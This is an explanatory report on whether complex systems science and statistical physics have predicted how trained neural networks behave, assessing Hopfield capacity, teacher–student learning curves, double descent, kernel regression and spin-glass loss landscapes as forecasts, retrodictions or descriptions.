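# Has complex systems science predicted how trained neural networks behave?

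## The four traditions and how a prediction is judged

Complex systems science studies how large numbers of interacting parts produce collective behaviour, as when molecules form a fluid or birds form a flock. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, also has many interacting parts. These are adjustable numbers, and the largest networks have hundreds of billions of them. Since the 1980s, physicists and complexity researchers have made claims about how such networks behave. Judging those claims requires checking the history as well as the mathematics, because a theory that predicted a result has achieved more than one that explained it afterwards.

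### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). Whatever the network learns is stored in these weights. The number of units in a layer is the network's *width*, and the number of layers is its *depth*.

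Training is the search for good weights. It starts at *initialisation*, when a program fills the weights with small random numbers. The program then runs the network on examples with known answers and computes the *loss*, a single number for how wrong the outputs are. Calculus supplies the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the program moves a short step the other way:

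new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The constant η is the *learning rate*. Training is very slow if it is too small, and the loss oscillates or grows without limit if it is too large. The program repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples, which makes the path noisy. A low loss on the training examples may only mean that the network has memorised them, so the number that matters is the *test loss*, the average error on data not used in training.

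*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers must infer the governing equations of many complex systems from observation, whereas the equation above is the governing equation for networks, and anyone can record every weight at every step. It is hard to predict what the equation does when architecture, data and learning rule interact across billions of weights. Networks are still a fairer test of complex systems science than brains or economies, because nobody can blame a failed prediction on an unknown law of motion.

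### Phase transitions, by way of a magnet

Much of the vocabulary comes from magnets. A fridge magnet stops sticking if it gets hot enough. Each of its atoms is a tiny magnet that tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat jostles the atoms at random. Below a certain temperature, enough atoms line up to make the whole piece magnetic, but above it they point in random directions and cancel out.

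That is a *phase transition*, an abrupt change in a system's collective state as a control variable, here temperature, passes a threshold. The *order parameter* is the measured quantity that shows which side of the transition the system is on, here the magnetisation, or average alignment of the atoms. In the standard model of a magnet, the magnetisation shrinks smoothly to zero at the threshold and stays there, so the transition is continuous. *Criticality* is the state of a system exactly at a continuous phase transition, where the fluctuations of its atoms are correlated across the whole system. Freezing water goes through a phase transition without criticality, because its density jumps.

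An exact calculation is hard, since each atom depends on its neighbours and they depend on theirs. *Mean-field theory* replaces the many influences on one atom by their average. Take the Ising model, in which every atom points either up or down; McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, calls it an emblematic toy model for collective behaviour. Let m be the magnetisation, T the temperature and T_c the threshold. An atom surrounded by an average alignment m will itself have the average alignment tanh(m T_c / T), where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. But this atom is no different from the rest, so its average must be m as well:

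m = tanh(m T_c / T)

Above T_c the only solution is m = 0. Below it two more appear, one pointing up and one down, and the magnet settles into one of them.

One line of algebra thus replaces a calculation over a huge number of atoms, but it can be inaccurate because real atoms have few close neighbours, and the average of a few things fluctuates. For atoms in a single row, each influencing only the next, the formula gives a transition that does not exist. Mean-field theory suits wide neural networks better, because each unit adds up thousands of inputs. For many random networks it is exact in the *infinite-width limit*, the simplified behaviour a network approaches as the number of units in each layer grows without bound, provided the initial weights shrink at the right rate as the layers widen. A theorist can then follow the statistics of the whole population of units instead of tracking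 each one.

### The four traditions

Statistical physics, the oldest of the four traditions, predicts the averages of a huge system without following its individual parts. It reached neural networks through *spin glasses*, magnetic alloys in which randomly chosen pairs of atoms tend to align while others tend to point in opposite directions, so no arrangement satisfies every pair. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a memory network in similar terms, with each stored memory as a low-energy state. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) trace the work from Hopfield's network to modern ones. They match loss to energy, weights to the orientations of the atoms, and training noise to temperature, but warn that the loss is not strictly an energy. The tradition's claims are often numerical, such as a curve of test error against the number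 of training examples. Many concern a *teacher–student model*, a solvable setting in which one network learns from examples labelled by another, known network.

Researchers in the criticality tradition argue that systems at or near a continuous transition have special abilities, because small disturbances can travel far through them without dying out or taking over. In a neural network, differences between two inputs fade as they pass through the layers at some settings and grow at others. The *edge of chaos* is the boundary between these settings, and the researchers claim that networks compute or train best close to it.

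Normally someone has to tune a system to its critical point, for example by setting the temperature in a laboratory. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach it without tuning. Their standard example is a sandpile. Grains added one at a time steepen the slope until avalanches of every size run down it and keep it at that steepness. More broadly, *self-organisation* means that a system settles into an ordered or critical state without outside control. For neural networks, the claim is that training by itself brings some measurable quantity to a particular value, or the weights to a particular pattern, though nobody aimed for it.

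Network science studies how much of a system's behavior follows from its pattern of links alone. *Complex systems in the spotlight* (Bianconi, Arenas and colleagues, 2023) restates one of the field's central results, that a network's resistance to random damage depends strongly on how its links are distributed, and that networks with a few heavily connected hubs behave very differently from regular grids. The corresponding claim for artificial neural networks is that some statistic of the wiring predicts how well the trained network performs.

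Some of these claims are easier to refute than others. Data can contradict a calculated curve at any point. The claim that a network operates "near criticality" is almost impossible to refute until someone specifies which quantity to measure and how close counts as near.

### What counts as complex systems science

Has complex systems science predicted anything about neural networks? The answer depends on who gets the credit for statistical physics.

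Many researchers would readily count statistical physics as part of complex systems science. *Complex systems in the spotlight* is a journal editorial in which 18 editors answered the same questions without reading each other's replies, and they largely agreed that a complex system has many elements and displays emergent phenomena. Bianconi's contribution describes a network approach, in which the randomness lies in which parts interact, alongside a spin-glass approach, in which it lies in whether each interaction is positive or negative. *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist* (Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala, 2026) likewise describes statistical physics as having a long history of studying complex systems. The 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, given for work on "complex physical systems", went half to Giorgio Parisi, a theorist of spin glasses, and half to two climate modellers.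 Some observers found that grouping odd, and *Physics of complex systems* (2022) quotes a complaint in *Scientific American* about the "vague umbrella of complex systems".

The Santa Fe Institute, the research centre in New Mexico that did most to establish complexity as a field, takes the narrower view. Its president, David Krakauer, told the physicist Sean Carroll in a podcast interview that the field studies "teleonomic matter", meaning matter with purpose. Such matter contains an encoding of its surroundings, as genomes, brains and computers do. This excludes hurricanes and galaxies, even though they form striking patterns. Krakauer also cited a 1948 classification by the mathematician Warren Weaver, who classed statistical mechanics as "disorganized complexity" and life as organised complexity. Yet in the same interview Krakauer named statistical mechanics as one of the four foundations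 of complexity science, along with evolution, control and computation.

A trained network looks like a complex system by Krakauer's test, since its weights encode something about its training data, but much of the mathematics physicists apply to it comes from the study of what Weaver called disorganised complexity. The histories of complexity science and statistical physics also overlap. The Santa Fe Institute's anthology of founding papers includes Hopfield's 1982 article, with an introduction, *Attractor Neural Networks*, by Sherrington, a physicist who helped create the best-known solvable model of a spin glass. The first part of *Emerging Syntheses in Science*, the SFI Press volume from the institute's founding meetings, opens with a chapter by Philip Anderson on how spin glasses connect biology, statistical mechanics and computer science.

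This report therefore judges the record of complex systems science under two definitions, a wide one that includes all four traditions and a narrow one that leaves out the statistical physics of learning and keeps criticality, self-organisation and network science. Some work falls on both sides of this division. For example, a mean-field calculation that locates the edge of chaos applies a method from statistical physics to an idea from the study of criticality.

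### Emergence and learning mechanics

The editors' definition depends on the word "emergent", whose meaning is disputed. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) require at least a coarser, shorter description of the system that still predicts what it will do. Fluid dynamics meets this condition because one can calculate a flow from a few bulk quantities without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. The change need not be sudden, although many writers on language models use "emergence" for sudden jumps in ability. McKenzie prefers the looser criterion of novelty, which requires only that the whole have a property its parts lack, as gold is shiny although a gold atom is not. McKenzie says nobody has established that unpredictability or discontinuity is either necessary or sufficient for emergence.

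The stricter definition is more useful for judging predictions because researchers can test it by writing down the short description, running it forward, and comparing the outcome with the network. Krakauer and colleagues caution that training adjusts every weight in a network individually, using information from an elaborate outside world, whereas a crystal's structure comes from identical parts following simple rules. A short description of the network may still exist, but it isn't guaranteed.

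Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to emerge, which they call "learning mechanics" and model on the physics of moving bodies. It would deal with aggregate quantities such as test loss, and aim to predict the typical case accurately instead of giving guarantees for the worst one. They want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, but above all they ask for falsifiable quantitative predictions. A useful theory would reduce trial and error in choosing training settings, lead to better tools for designing datasets, and put safety work on firmer foundations, which safety researchers also hope for. "Humble" means stating where the theory stops working.

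Simon and colleagues hold one of their own assumptions to this standard. Like most theorists who study infinitely large networks, they assume that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, and that being finite saves computation but typically reduces performance. They say that a general benefit from finite size that could not be had any other way would refute this. They also admit that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and they expect that theory could settle ten listed open questions within the next decade. Their paper collects evidence that such a theory is forming, but each result still has to be checked separately against their list of requirements.

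### Five questions and three verdicts

Five questions turn that standard into something one can apply to a particular claim.

1. Did the claim come before the result, or independently of it? Publication dates usually settle this. A later calculation can still qualify if nothing in it drew on the result.
2. How many constants did the theorists fit to the result? With enough adjustable constants a formula will pass through almost any handful of points. Constants fitted on small networks and then carried unchanged to large ones do not count against a claim about the large ones.
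3. How close to practice was the tested network? A single layer learning from random numbers is a long way from a language model.
4. Did the claim beat a simple baseline? Often the baseline is a ruler laid along the last few measurements.
5. Could anyone act on it in advance? This is *engineering leverage*, the extent to which a result tells someone what to change or expect before training or deploying a model.

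Claims fall into three kinds, depending mainly on the answers to the first two questions. A *forecast* states a measurable outcome before the measurement, or computes it without fitting any constant to that outcome. For example, a theorist publishes a formula by which a network's test loss will halve when its training set grows eightfold, and an engineer later trains the network and finds the halving. A *retrodiction* derives a result that was already known. The same formula would be a retrodiction if engineers had already seen the halving and the theorist had set out to explain it. A *description* summarises data with a concept or a fitted curve, and no outcome could have contradicted it. For example, a researcher plots the losses of twenty networks, notices a bend and calls it a phase transition, without specifying an order parameter or any measurement that would show the name to be wrong.

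The labels do not measure how useful a claim is. An engineer can learn from a retrodiction which setting controls a well-known problem that nobody had been able to fix, while a good forecast may concern a quantity that no one has reason to change.

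## Learning curves: how test error changes with the amount of data

A *learning curve* plots a model's test error against the number of examples it trained on. Statistical physicists have calculated such curves since the late 1980s. They developed the mathematics from slightly older work on how many memories a network of a given size can store.

### How much a Hopfield network can store

Hopfield's 1982 network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and a connection between every pair. A memory, or pattern, is one particular setting of all N units. To store p patterns, one sets the connection between units i and j to

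J_ij = (1/N) × sum over the p patterns of ξ_i ξ_j

where ξ_i is the value of unit i in a pattern. Two units that agree in most patterns get a positive connection. For recall, the network starts from a damaged pattern, and each unit repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others. Kinzel, in *Physics of Neural Networks*, shows a network of 400 units and 30 patterns that restores a noisy letter A after four updates per unit.

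Each pattern added to a Hopfield network interferes with the recall of the others. Hopfield concluded from simulations and a rough noise estimate that recall breaks down when the number of patterns, p, is somewhere between 0.1N and 0.2N, where N is the number of units. Two other researchers then proved that the exact patterns are stable only when p is below N/(2 ln N). For a million units, this limit is about 36,000 patterns, compared with 100,000 to 200,000 by Hopfield's estimate, and the gap widens as the network grows.

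Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, reconciled the two results. Let m be the overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, and let α = p/N. In the absence of thermal noise they found

m = erf( m / √(2αr) )

Here erf is an S-shaped curve much like tanh, and αr is the variance of the interference from the other patterns, which a further equation determines. This is the magnet's equation with interference in place of heat. It has a solution with m close to 1 when α is below 0.138, but above that the only solution is m = 0. At the threshold m is still 0.967, so about 1.5% of the units are wrong. Recall is therefore nearly perfect up to the threshold and fails completely above it. The stricter bound of N/(2 ln N) applies when every unit must be correct.

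Hopfield had already seen the breakdown and roughly where it occurred, and Amit and colleagues cite the agreement with his estimate. But they calculated the third digit of 0.138, the 1.5% and the abruptness without fitting any constant, so these results meet the definition of a forecast. They also warned that a simplifying assumption might put their threshold slightly too low. According to Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, later work without that assumption changed the estimates only slightly.

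### The replica method

The calculation relied on the *replica method*, which theorists of spin glasses had developed in the 1970s. Physicists describe a system by a sum Z over all its possible states, in which low-energy states count for more. The logarithm of Z yields the averages they want. In a Hopfield network Z depends on the stored patterns, which are random, so the theorist needs the average of ln Z over all possible sets of patterns. Averaging a logarithm is hard, whereas averaging a power of Z is often feasible, and the two are related by

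ln Z = limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n shrinks to zero

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the same network with the same patterns. After averaging over the patterns, the expression depends only on a few overlaps, which measure how closely the copies resemble one another and the stored pattern. The theorist solves for these overlaps, then treats n as a continuous variable and lets it go to zero.

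That last step has no general justification. The theorist usually also assumes that all the copies are interchangeable, the assumption Amit and colleagues flagged. Replica results therefore need checking by simulation or a later proof.

In 1987 Elizabeth Gardner fixed the patterns and computed the volume of all connection strengths that would store them, whereas the earlier calculation had fixed the connections and summed over the states of the units. For random patterns this volume shrinks to zero at p = 2N, about fourteen times what Hopfield's rule achieves. The same approach works for learning, because training examples also rule out all weights that don't fit them.

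### Teacher and student

Random patterns contain no rule, so a network that stores them has nothing to generalise. In a teacher–student model, the theorist supplies a rule, called the teacher. The simplest teacher is a *perceptron*, a single unit that labels each input +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of the input's N numbers. The student is another perceptron, trained on P random inputs with the teacher's labels. If R is the overlap between their weights, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the student mislabels a fraction arccos(R)/π of new inputs. A replica calculation gives R, and therefore the learning curve, as a function of α = P/N, the number of examples per weight.

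When the weights can take any value, the error falls smoothly. In 1990 Géza Györgyi, and independently Haim Sompolinsky, Naftali Tishby and Sebastian Seung, found that when the weights can only be +1 or −1, the error drops abruptly to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight.

A rough count shows where the jump comes from. Consider all students with a fraction δ of their weights wrong. There are about exp(N s) of them, where s = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). Each example rules out such a student with probability ε = arccos(1 − 2δ)/π, so after αN examples the expected number of survivors is

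exp( N [ s + α ln(1 − ε) ] )

For small δ, the error rate ε is proportional to √δ, which is much larger than s. Students that nearly match the teacher are few but make relatively many mistakes, so the examples eliminate them early. The wrong students that last longest have about 15% of their weights wrong and mislabel about a quarter of all inputs. Once they are gone, only the teacher's own weights remain, and the error drops from about a quarter directly to zero. This count puts the threshold at 1.45, which is too high because a few unusual training sets with very many surviving students inflate the average. The replica method, which describes the typical training set, gives 1.25.

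Nobody fitted a constant here either, and Gabrié and colleagues report that mathematicians proved the replica solution for the ideal perceptron student in 2018. But the result covers only one layer with random inputs, and it gives only the number of examples that contain enough information to identify the teacher. A real training procedure must still find the teacher's weights among 2^N candidates, and it may fail even with far more examples.

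### Double descent

Statistics textbooks used to teach that test error first falls and then rises as a model gains adjustable numbers, because a large model starts to fit the noise in its training data. In work released in 2018 and published in 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that test error often falls again as the model grows further. The peak comes when the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. They named this pattern *double descent*.

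Linear regression shows the same thing with exact numbers. Let each input consist of d = 100 independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let each label be a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance s². The model estimates the 100 weights from n examples. With more than 100 examples no choice of weights fits every label, and least squares finds the best compromise. With fewer than 100, infinitely many choices fit perfectly, and minimum-norm regression takes the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. On average, noise in the training labels adds this much to the test error:

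s² · d/(n − d − 1) when n is above the threshold

s² · n/(d − n − 1) when n is below it

Below the threshold, the test error also has a bias term, because n examples give information about the true weights in only n of the 100 directions. This term equals the variance of the noise-free labels times 1 − n/d.

| Examples n | Noise term | Bias term, as a share of the noise-free variance |
|---|---|---|
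| 50 | 1.0 s² | 50% |
| 90 | 10 s² | 10% |
| 110 | 11.1 s² | 0 |
| 200 | 1.0 s² | 0 |

Going from 50 examples to 90 raises this model's test error, unless the noise-free variance is more than about 22 times s². This happens because, with nearly as many examples as weights, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions, and only very large weights along those directions can reproduce the noise in the labels. With far fewer examples, many perfect fits exist, including some with small weights. A penalty on large weights, one form of *regularisation*, flattens the peak in test error.

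Physicists found this peak thirty years before it got its name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Vallet and coworkers, who in 1989 measured it on artificial data for a classifier trained by minimum-norm regression and showed that regularisation helps. Opper and coworkers derived it for very large systems a year later, and in 1992 Anders Krogh and John Hertz worked out how label noise degrades a linear perceptron near the threshold. The physicists often plotted error against the ratio of examples to weights, so adding data and shrinking the model appear as the same change. Robert Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000. Loog and colleagues add that some methods, such as the linear support vector machine, show no peak.

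All of these models were linear in their weights, and none of the papers included a prediction for deep networks. The closest seems to be a 2017 paper by Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe. They solved the training of linear networks and concluded that overfitting is worst when the effective number of free weights equals the number of examples, so both larger and smaller networks can do better. Their claim was qualitatively right, but they gave no formula for the peak in test error in a deep network whose layers all learn. About a year later, in late 2018, a group of physicists who had compared the fitting threshold to the jamming of packed grains measured a peak in fully connected networks. In December 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed it in large image and translation networks, along with cases in which more data increased the error.

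Double descent in deep networks, then, was discovered by experiment, and theory explained its shape afterwards. By then the older work was no longer well known. A forum post from the week of Nakkiran's paper, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, credits Belkin and colleagues with the first discovery. Yet the older papers already contained usable advice, which was to regularise or to stay well away from the threshold on either side.

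### Wide networks as kernel machines

The regression example is closer to a neural network than it looks. Write θ for the list of all the network's weights and θ₀ for their values at initialisation. If training moves the weights only a little, the output for an input x is nearly

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. This *linearised network* is a straight-line function of its weights. Training it with squared error is linear regression, with the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) in the place of the 100 Gaussian numbers. All that matters about two inputs x and x′ is the product ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), which measures how far a training step on one of them changes the output on the other. This product is the *neural tangent kernel*. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved that in the infinite-width limit, under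 a common way of scaling the weights, the approximation becomes exact and the kernel stays fixed throughout training.

A *kernel* is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and kernel regression predicts a label for a new input by combining the training labels according to these scores. Simon and colleagues count it among the solvable settings of deep learning, which they compare to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. Its learning curve follows from splitting the function to be learned into components, the kernel's eigenfunctions. Component i has a size v_i in the target and an eigenvalue λ_i, which measures how readily the kernel learns it. Without regularisation the equations are

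n = Σ L_i, where L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

test error = n/(n − Σ L_i²) × [ Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + s² ]

The first line determines κ, a cut-off that falls as n grows. L_i is the fraction of component i that the model has learned, and these fractions always add up to the number of examples. The factor in front of the bracket produces double descent. For 100 equal eigenvalues and 90 examples, every L_i is 0.9 and the factor is 10. Subtracting the noise in the test labels leaves a noise term of 9 s². The exact value in the table is 10 s², and the discrepancy vanishes for large systems.

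Several groups arrived at these equations between 2001 and 2021. Abdulkadir Canatar, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived them with the replica method and tested them on image data in 2021. James Simon and coworkers derived them a different way in a paper published in 2023. But to use the equations, researchers had to build a huge table of similarities between real images and compute its eigenvalues numerically.

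Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, removed that step for kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, such as the tangent kernels of fully connected networks. The eigenfunctions of these kernels are approximately Hermite polynomials, a family whose members are uncorrelated on Gaussian data. Each eigenvalue is a constant times a product of the data's variances along its principal directions. For example, the product of the first two coordinates has eigenvalue c_2 γ_1 γ_2, where γ_1 and γ_2 are the variances along the first two principal directions and c_2 depends on the kernel and the overall size of the inputs. They proved this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. For real images, they offered it as a claim that experiments could refute.

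The calculated learning curves closely followed the measured ones on CIFAR-5m (small synthetic images), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. For chosen polynomial targets, the theory also gave the number of examples needed to halve the error, whereas most earlier theory gave only the rate of growth. Karkada and colleagues fitted no constants to the curves, so these count as forecasts. The forecasts do require the components v_i of the target, which Karkada and colleagues estimated from the true labels, so an engineer would need a good labelled sample before making one.

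The approximation fails if the kernel is too narrow for the spread of the data. For some kernels, it also fails if the data vary in too few directions. It needs data that look roughly Gaussian, and it fits more complex data better. The fit gets worse from CIFAR to SVHN, then to the handwritten digits of MNIST, and then to ordinary tabular data.

A more serious limit is that a fixed kernel never learns *features*, the intermediate quantities a network builds in its hidden layers to suit the task. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks that do learn features and found that the time they took to learn each polynomial was still proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the polynomial's eigenvalue. They gave no learning curve for these networks.

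### Multilayer networks that learn features

Calculating such a curve had been an open problem for decades. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues solved a version of it in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025; published in *Physical Review X* in 2026). In their version, the teacher and student are fully connected networks of the same shape, with hidden layers about as wide as the input. The number of examples n is proportional to the square of the input size d, and therefore comparable to the number of weights. The student is given the correct statistics of the teacher's random weights and makes the best possible use of the data, so its error is a lower bound for any training method. Barbier and colleagues computed that error by combining the replica method with an integral from random matrix theory.

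With little data, the student reproduces only the simple part of the teacher's function, which for one hidden layer is a linear and a quadratic approximation. None of its hidden units resembles any of the teacher's. Past a threshold in n/d², individual units begin to align with individual units of the teacher, and the error falls. This transition is called *specialisation*. Units with a strong influence on the output specialise first, and in networks with two hidden layers, the layer nearest the input specialises before the deeper one. Kernel methods cannot specialise. In one comparison, the optimal network had a lower error than a model with fixed random features, even though that model had about three times as many adjustable parameters.

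Most of the tests used random Gaussian inputs of 150 to 300 numbers, with labels from a random teacher network. The measured errors were close to the predicted curve. But to reach the specialised part of the curve, Barbier and colleagues had to start their sampling algorithm at or near the teacher's own weights, which are unknown in a real problem. When the sampler started from random weights in a network with one hidden layer, it got stuck at the error of the unspecialised solution. The time it took to escape that solution grew exponentially with the input dimension d for teachers whose output weights took only a few distinct values. The tests were inconclusive for Gaussian output weights.

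Adam, a standard training algorithm, also stalled. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, it stopped at twice the unspecialised error, the value the theory gives for a single random draw from the unspecialised solutions. When the student had 500 hidden units and the teacher 100, the error fell to about 1.2 times the unspecialised error, the value the theory gives for an average of five draws. So the calculation was accurate for an algorithm that engineers use, in the regime where that algorithm fails to find the best solution.

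The only test on real images used MNIST digits reduced to 12 × 12 pixels. A random network supplied the labels, so the student was not learning to recognise digits. Theory and experiment agreed except when data were scarce. Barbier and colleagues suspect the mismatch arises because the images vary far more in a few directions than in the rest, which their theory ignores. In *How AI Learns*, Foffano quotes Rudy Skerk, one of the group, who describes the result as the best performance possible "on a very specific task". The group next wants to find out whether the training algorithms used in practice can reach that performance.

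## Spin glasses: does training get stuck in bad solutions?

In the tests by Barbier and colleagues, training stalled at a poor solution although a better one existed. Researchers had worried about this since the late 1980s, when small networks often trained well from one random start and badly from another. Many turned to kernel machines and other methods with a *convex* loss, which is bowl-shaped and has no poor valleys to trap training. But larger networks kept reaching nearly the same performance from every start. In 2014 two groups tried to explain this using the physics of random landscapes.

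### Valleys and saddles

If atoms A and B in a spin glass tend to align, B and C tend to align, and A and C tend to point in opposite directions, no arrangement satisfies all three pairs. Six of the eight possible arrangements leave exactly one pair unsatisfied, so they tie for the lowest energy. In a large spin glass, an enormous number of arrangements nearly tie for the lowest energy, and moving between them can require flipping many atoms and passing through higher-energy states. Physicists picture the energy as the height of a landscape with a huge number of valleys separated by ridges. When a spin glass cools quickly, it usually ends up in a valley far above the lowest one.

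The training loss is also a landscape, with one direction for each weight. Gradient descent slows down near *critical points*, where the gradient is zero. The eigenvalues of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measure the curvature there. If they are all positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are negative, it is a *saddle point*, like a mountain pass, and some directions still lead downhill.

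In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued that saddle points obstruct training far more than bad minima do. They started from a 2007 calculation by Alan Bray and David Dean about random functions of many variables. A critical point of such a function, where the slope is zero, is a local minimum only if the curvature is positive in every direction. If each of 100 curvatures were independently as likely to be positive as negative, all of them would be positive at about one critical point in 10³⁰. In Bray and Dean's functions, the signs also depend on the function's value, which corresponds to the error in training. Critical points with high error have many negative curvatures, and the fraction of negative ones shrinks as the error falls, so nearly all local minima lie close to the lowest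 possible error.

Dauphin and colleagues tested this by training small networks on images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels and searching for critical points near the training paths. The fraction of negative curvatures rose with the error, as the calculation implied. But the curvatures did not follow the predicted semicircular distribution, and many more than expected were close to zero. The predicted relation between error and curvature therefore held, though the prediction was qualitative and the networks were small.

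Gradient descent escapes from saddles, but slowly. Along a direction with curvature −λ, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 + ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If ηλ is 0.001, moving ten times further away takes about 2,300 steps. Newton's method, which divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, is fast but moves towards the saddle when the curvature is negative. Dauphin and colleagues divided by the absolute value of the curvature instead. On a network with seven hidden layers, ordinary training stalled at an error of 1.0, and their method then reduced it to 0.57. The previous record was 0.69. But calculating the curvature takes a lot of computation for large networks, and the method did not become a standard tool.

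### From a network to a spin glass

Dauphin and colleagues had no derivation linking networks to random functions. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, supplied one. They considered a network of ReLU units with H layers of weights and a single output. A signal can take many paths from the inputs to the output, and the output is a sum over all of them:

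output = constant × sum over paths of (input × switch × product of the H weights on the path)

The switch is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. So far this is exact. Choromanska and colleagues then made four assumptions:

1. Every path has its own input, an independent Gaussian random number.
2. Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the inputs.
3. A smaller set of Λ distinct weights can stand in for all the weights, and every product of H of them occurs equally often. Λ is the H-th root of the number of paths.
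4. The average squared weight is fixed.

Apart from constants, the loss then becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) × sum over all i₁, …, i_H of X(i₁, …, i_H) w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H)

where the X's are independent Gaussian numbers. This is the energy of a *spherical spin glass*, in which the atoms' orientations can take any value, subject to the fixed average square, and interact in groups of H.

Mathematicians had already worked out where the spin glass's critical points lie. For large Λ, all local minima fall in a narrow band just above the lowest energy, and critical points above the band are almost certainly saddles with many downhill directions. With H = 3, the band covers about the lowest 1.5% of the range from the lowest energy to zero. Gradient descent should therefore get stuck near the top of the band, at a minimum almost as good as the best one. Reaching the best one would take exponentially long,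 because the energy barriers around each minimum grow with Λ.

The independence assumptions distort a real network the most. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has a million paths from input to output. Each input number feeds 10,000 of those paths, but the model gives every path its own independent random number. It also replaces the network's 20,100 weights with 100. The labels contribute only a constant to the final formula, so the predicted landscape is the same whether the network is learning to recognise digits or memorising random labels.

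Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on 10 × 10 pixel images of digits. The final losses clustered more tightly as the networks grew, much as the energies did in simulated spin glasses. But the comparison was loose, because Choromanska and colleagues plotted test loss, whereas the theory concerns training loss, and they first rescaled the losses using a formula with two fitted constants. They also found that the correlation between training and test loss fell as the networks grew, from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, which suggests that searching for the very lowest training loss is of little use.

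A year later, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether anyone could drop some of them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLU units but still described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer tries to derive explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses, and instead uses spin glasses as a simple setting for studying gradient descent.

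### Training compared with a glass

If the loss behaved like a spin-glass energy, training should slow down and stop as a glass does. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) tested this on four networks, ranging from one with a single hidden layer to an 18-layer image classifier. Ben Arous and LeCun co-wrote both this paper and the original spin-glass paper.

A characteristic sign of a glass is *ageing*, which means that the longer the system has been settling, the more slowly it changes. To detect it, Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured how far the weights moved between step t_w and step t_w + t:

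Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = average over all weights of [w(t_w + t) − w(t_w)]²

A system is ageing if the distance it moves during a time t also depends on t_w, the time it had already been running. A simulated three-spin glass kept ageing, and the neural networks aged too while their loss was falling. Both systems slowed down because the landscape had a growing number of nearly flat directions, rather than because ridges blocked their way.

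The glass stayed stuck well above its lowest energy, but the networks' training loss approached zero, its lowest possible value. After correcting for changes in the training noise, Baity-Jesi and colleagues found that ageing then stopped and the weights drifted at random at near-zero loss. The evidence for this last stage is weaker for the 18-layer network, which they could not train for long enough. When they cut the single-layer network from 10,000 hidden units to 10, its loss levelled off above zero and its weights behaved like a glass. They conjectured that a phase transition separates networks with plenty of weights, which are easy to train, from networks with too few, which are hard to train and glassy.

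### Paths between solutions

The spin-glass model also implies that ridges of high loss separate good solutions. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) looked for these ridges with a method chemists use to find the easiest route for a molecule to change shape. They trained the same image network from different random starts, then placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two of the results, where the loss is high. They adjusted each intermediate network to lower its loss, but moved it only at right angles to the chain so that it did not end up at one of the two ends. They added more networks wherever the loss along the chain still had a bump.

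The chain settled on a curved path along which the training loss was almost the same as at the ends, and the error rate on test images rose only slightly. The solutions still differed, since no two of the residual or densely connected networks shared more than 70% of their mistakes. Timur Garipov and colleagues found such paths independently in the same year. Daniel Freeman and Joan Bruna had anticipated the result in 2016, when they showed that in networks with one hidden layer, the ridge between two solutions shrinks as the layer widens.

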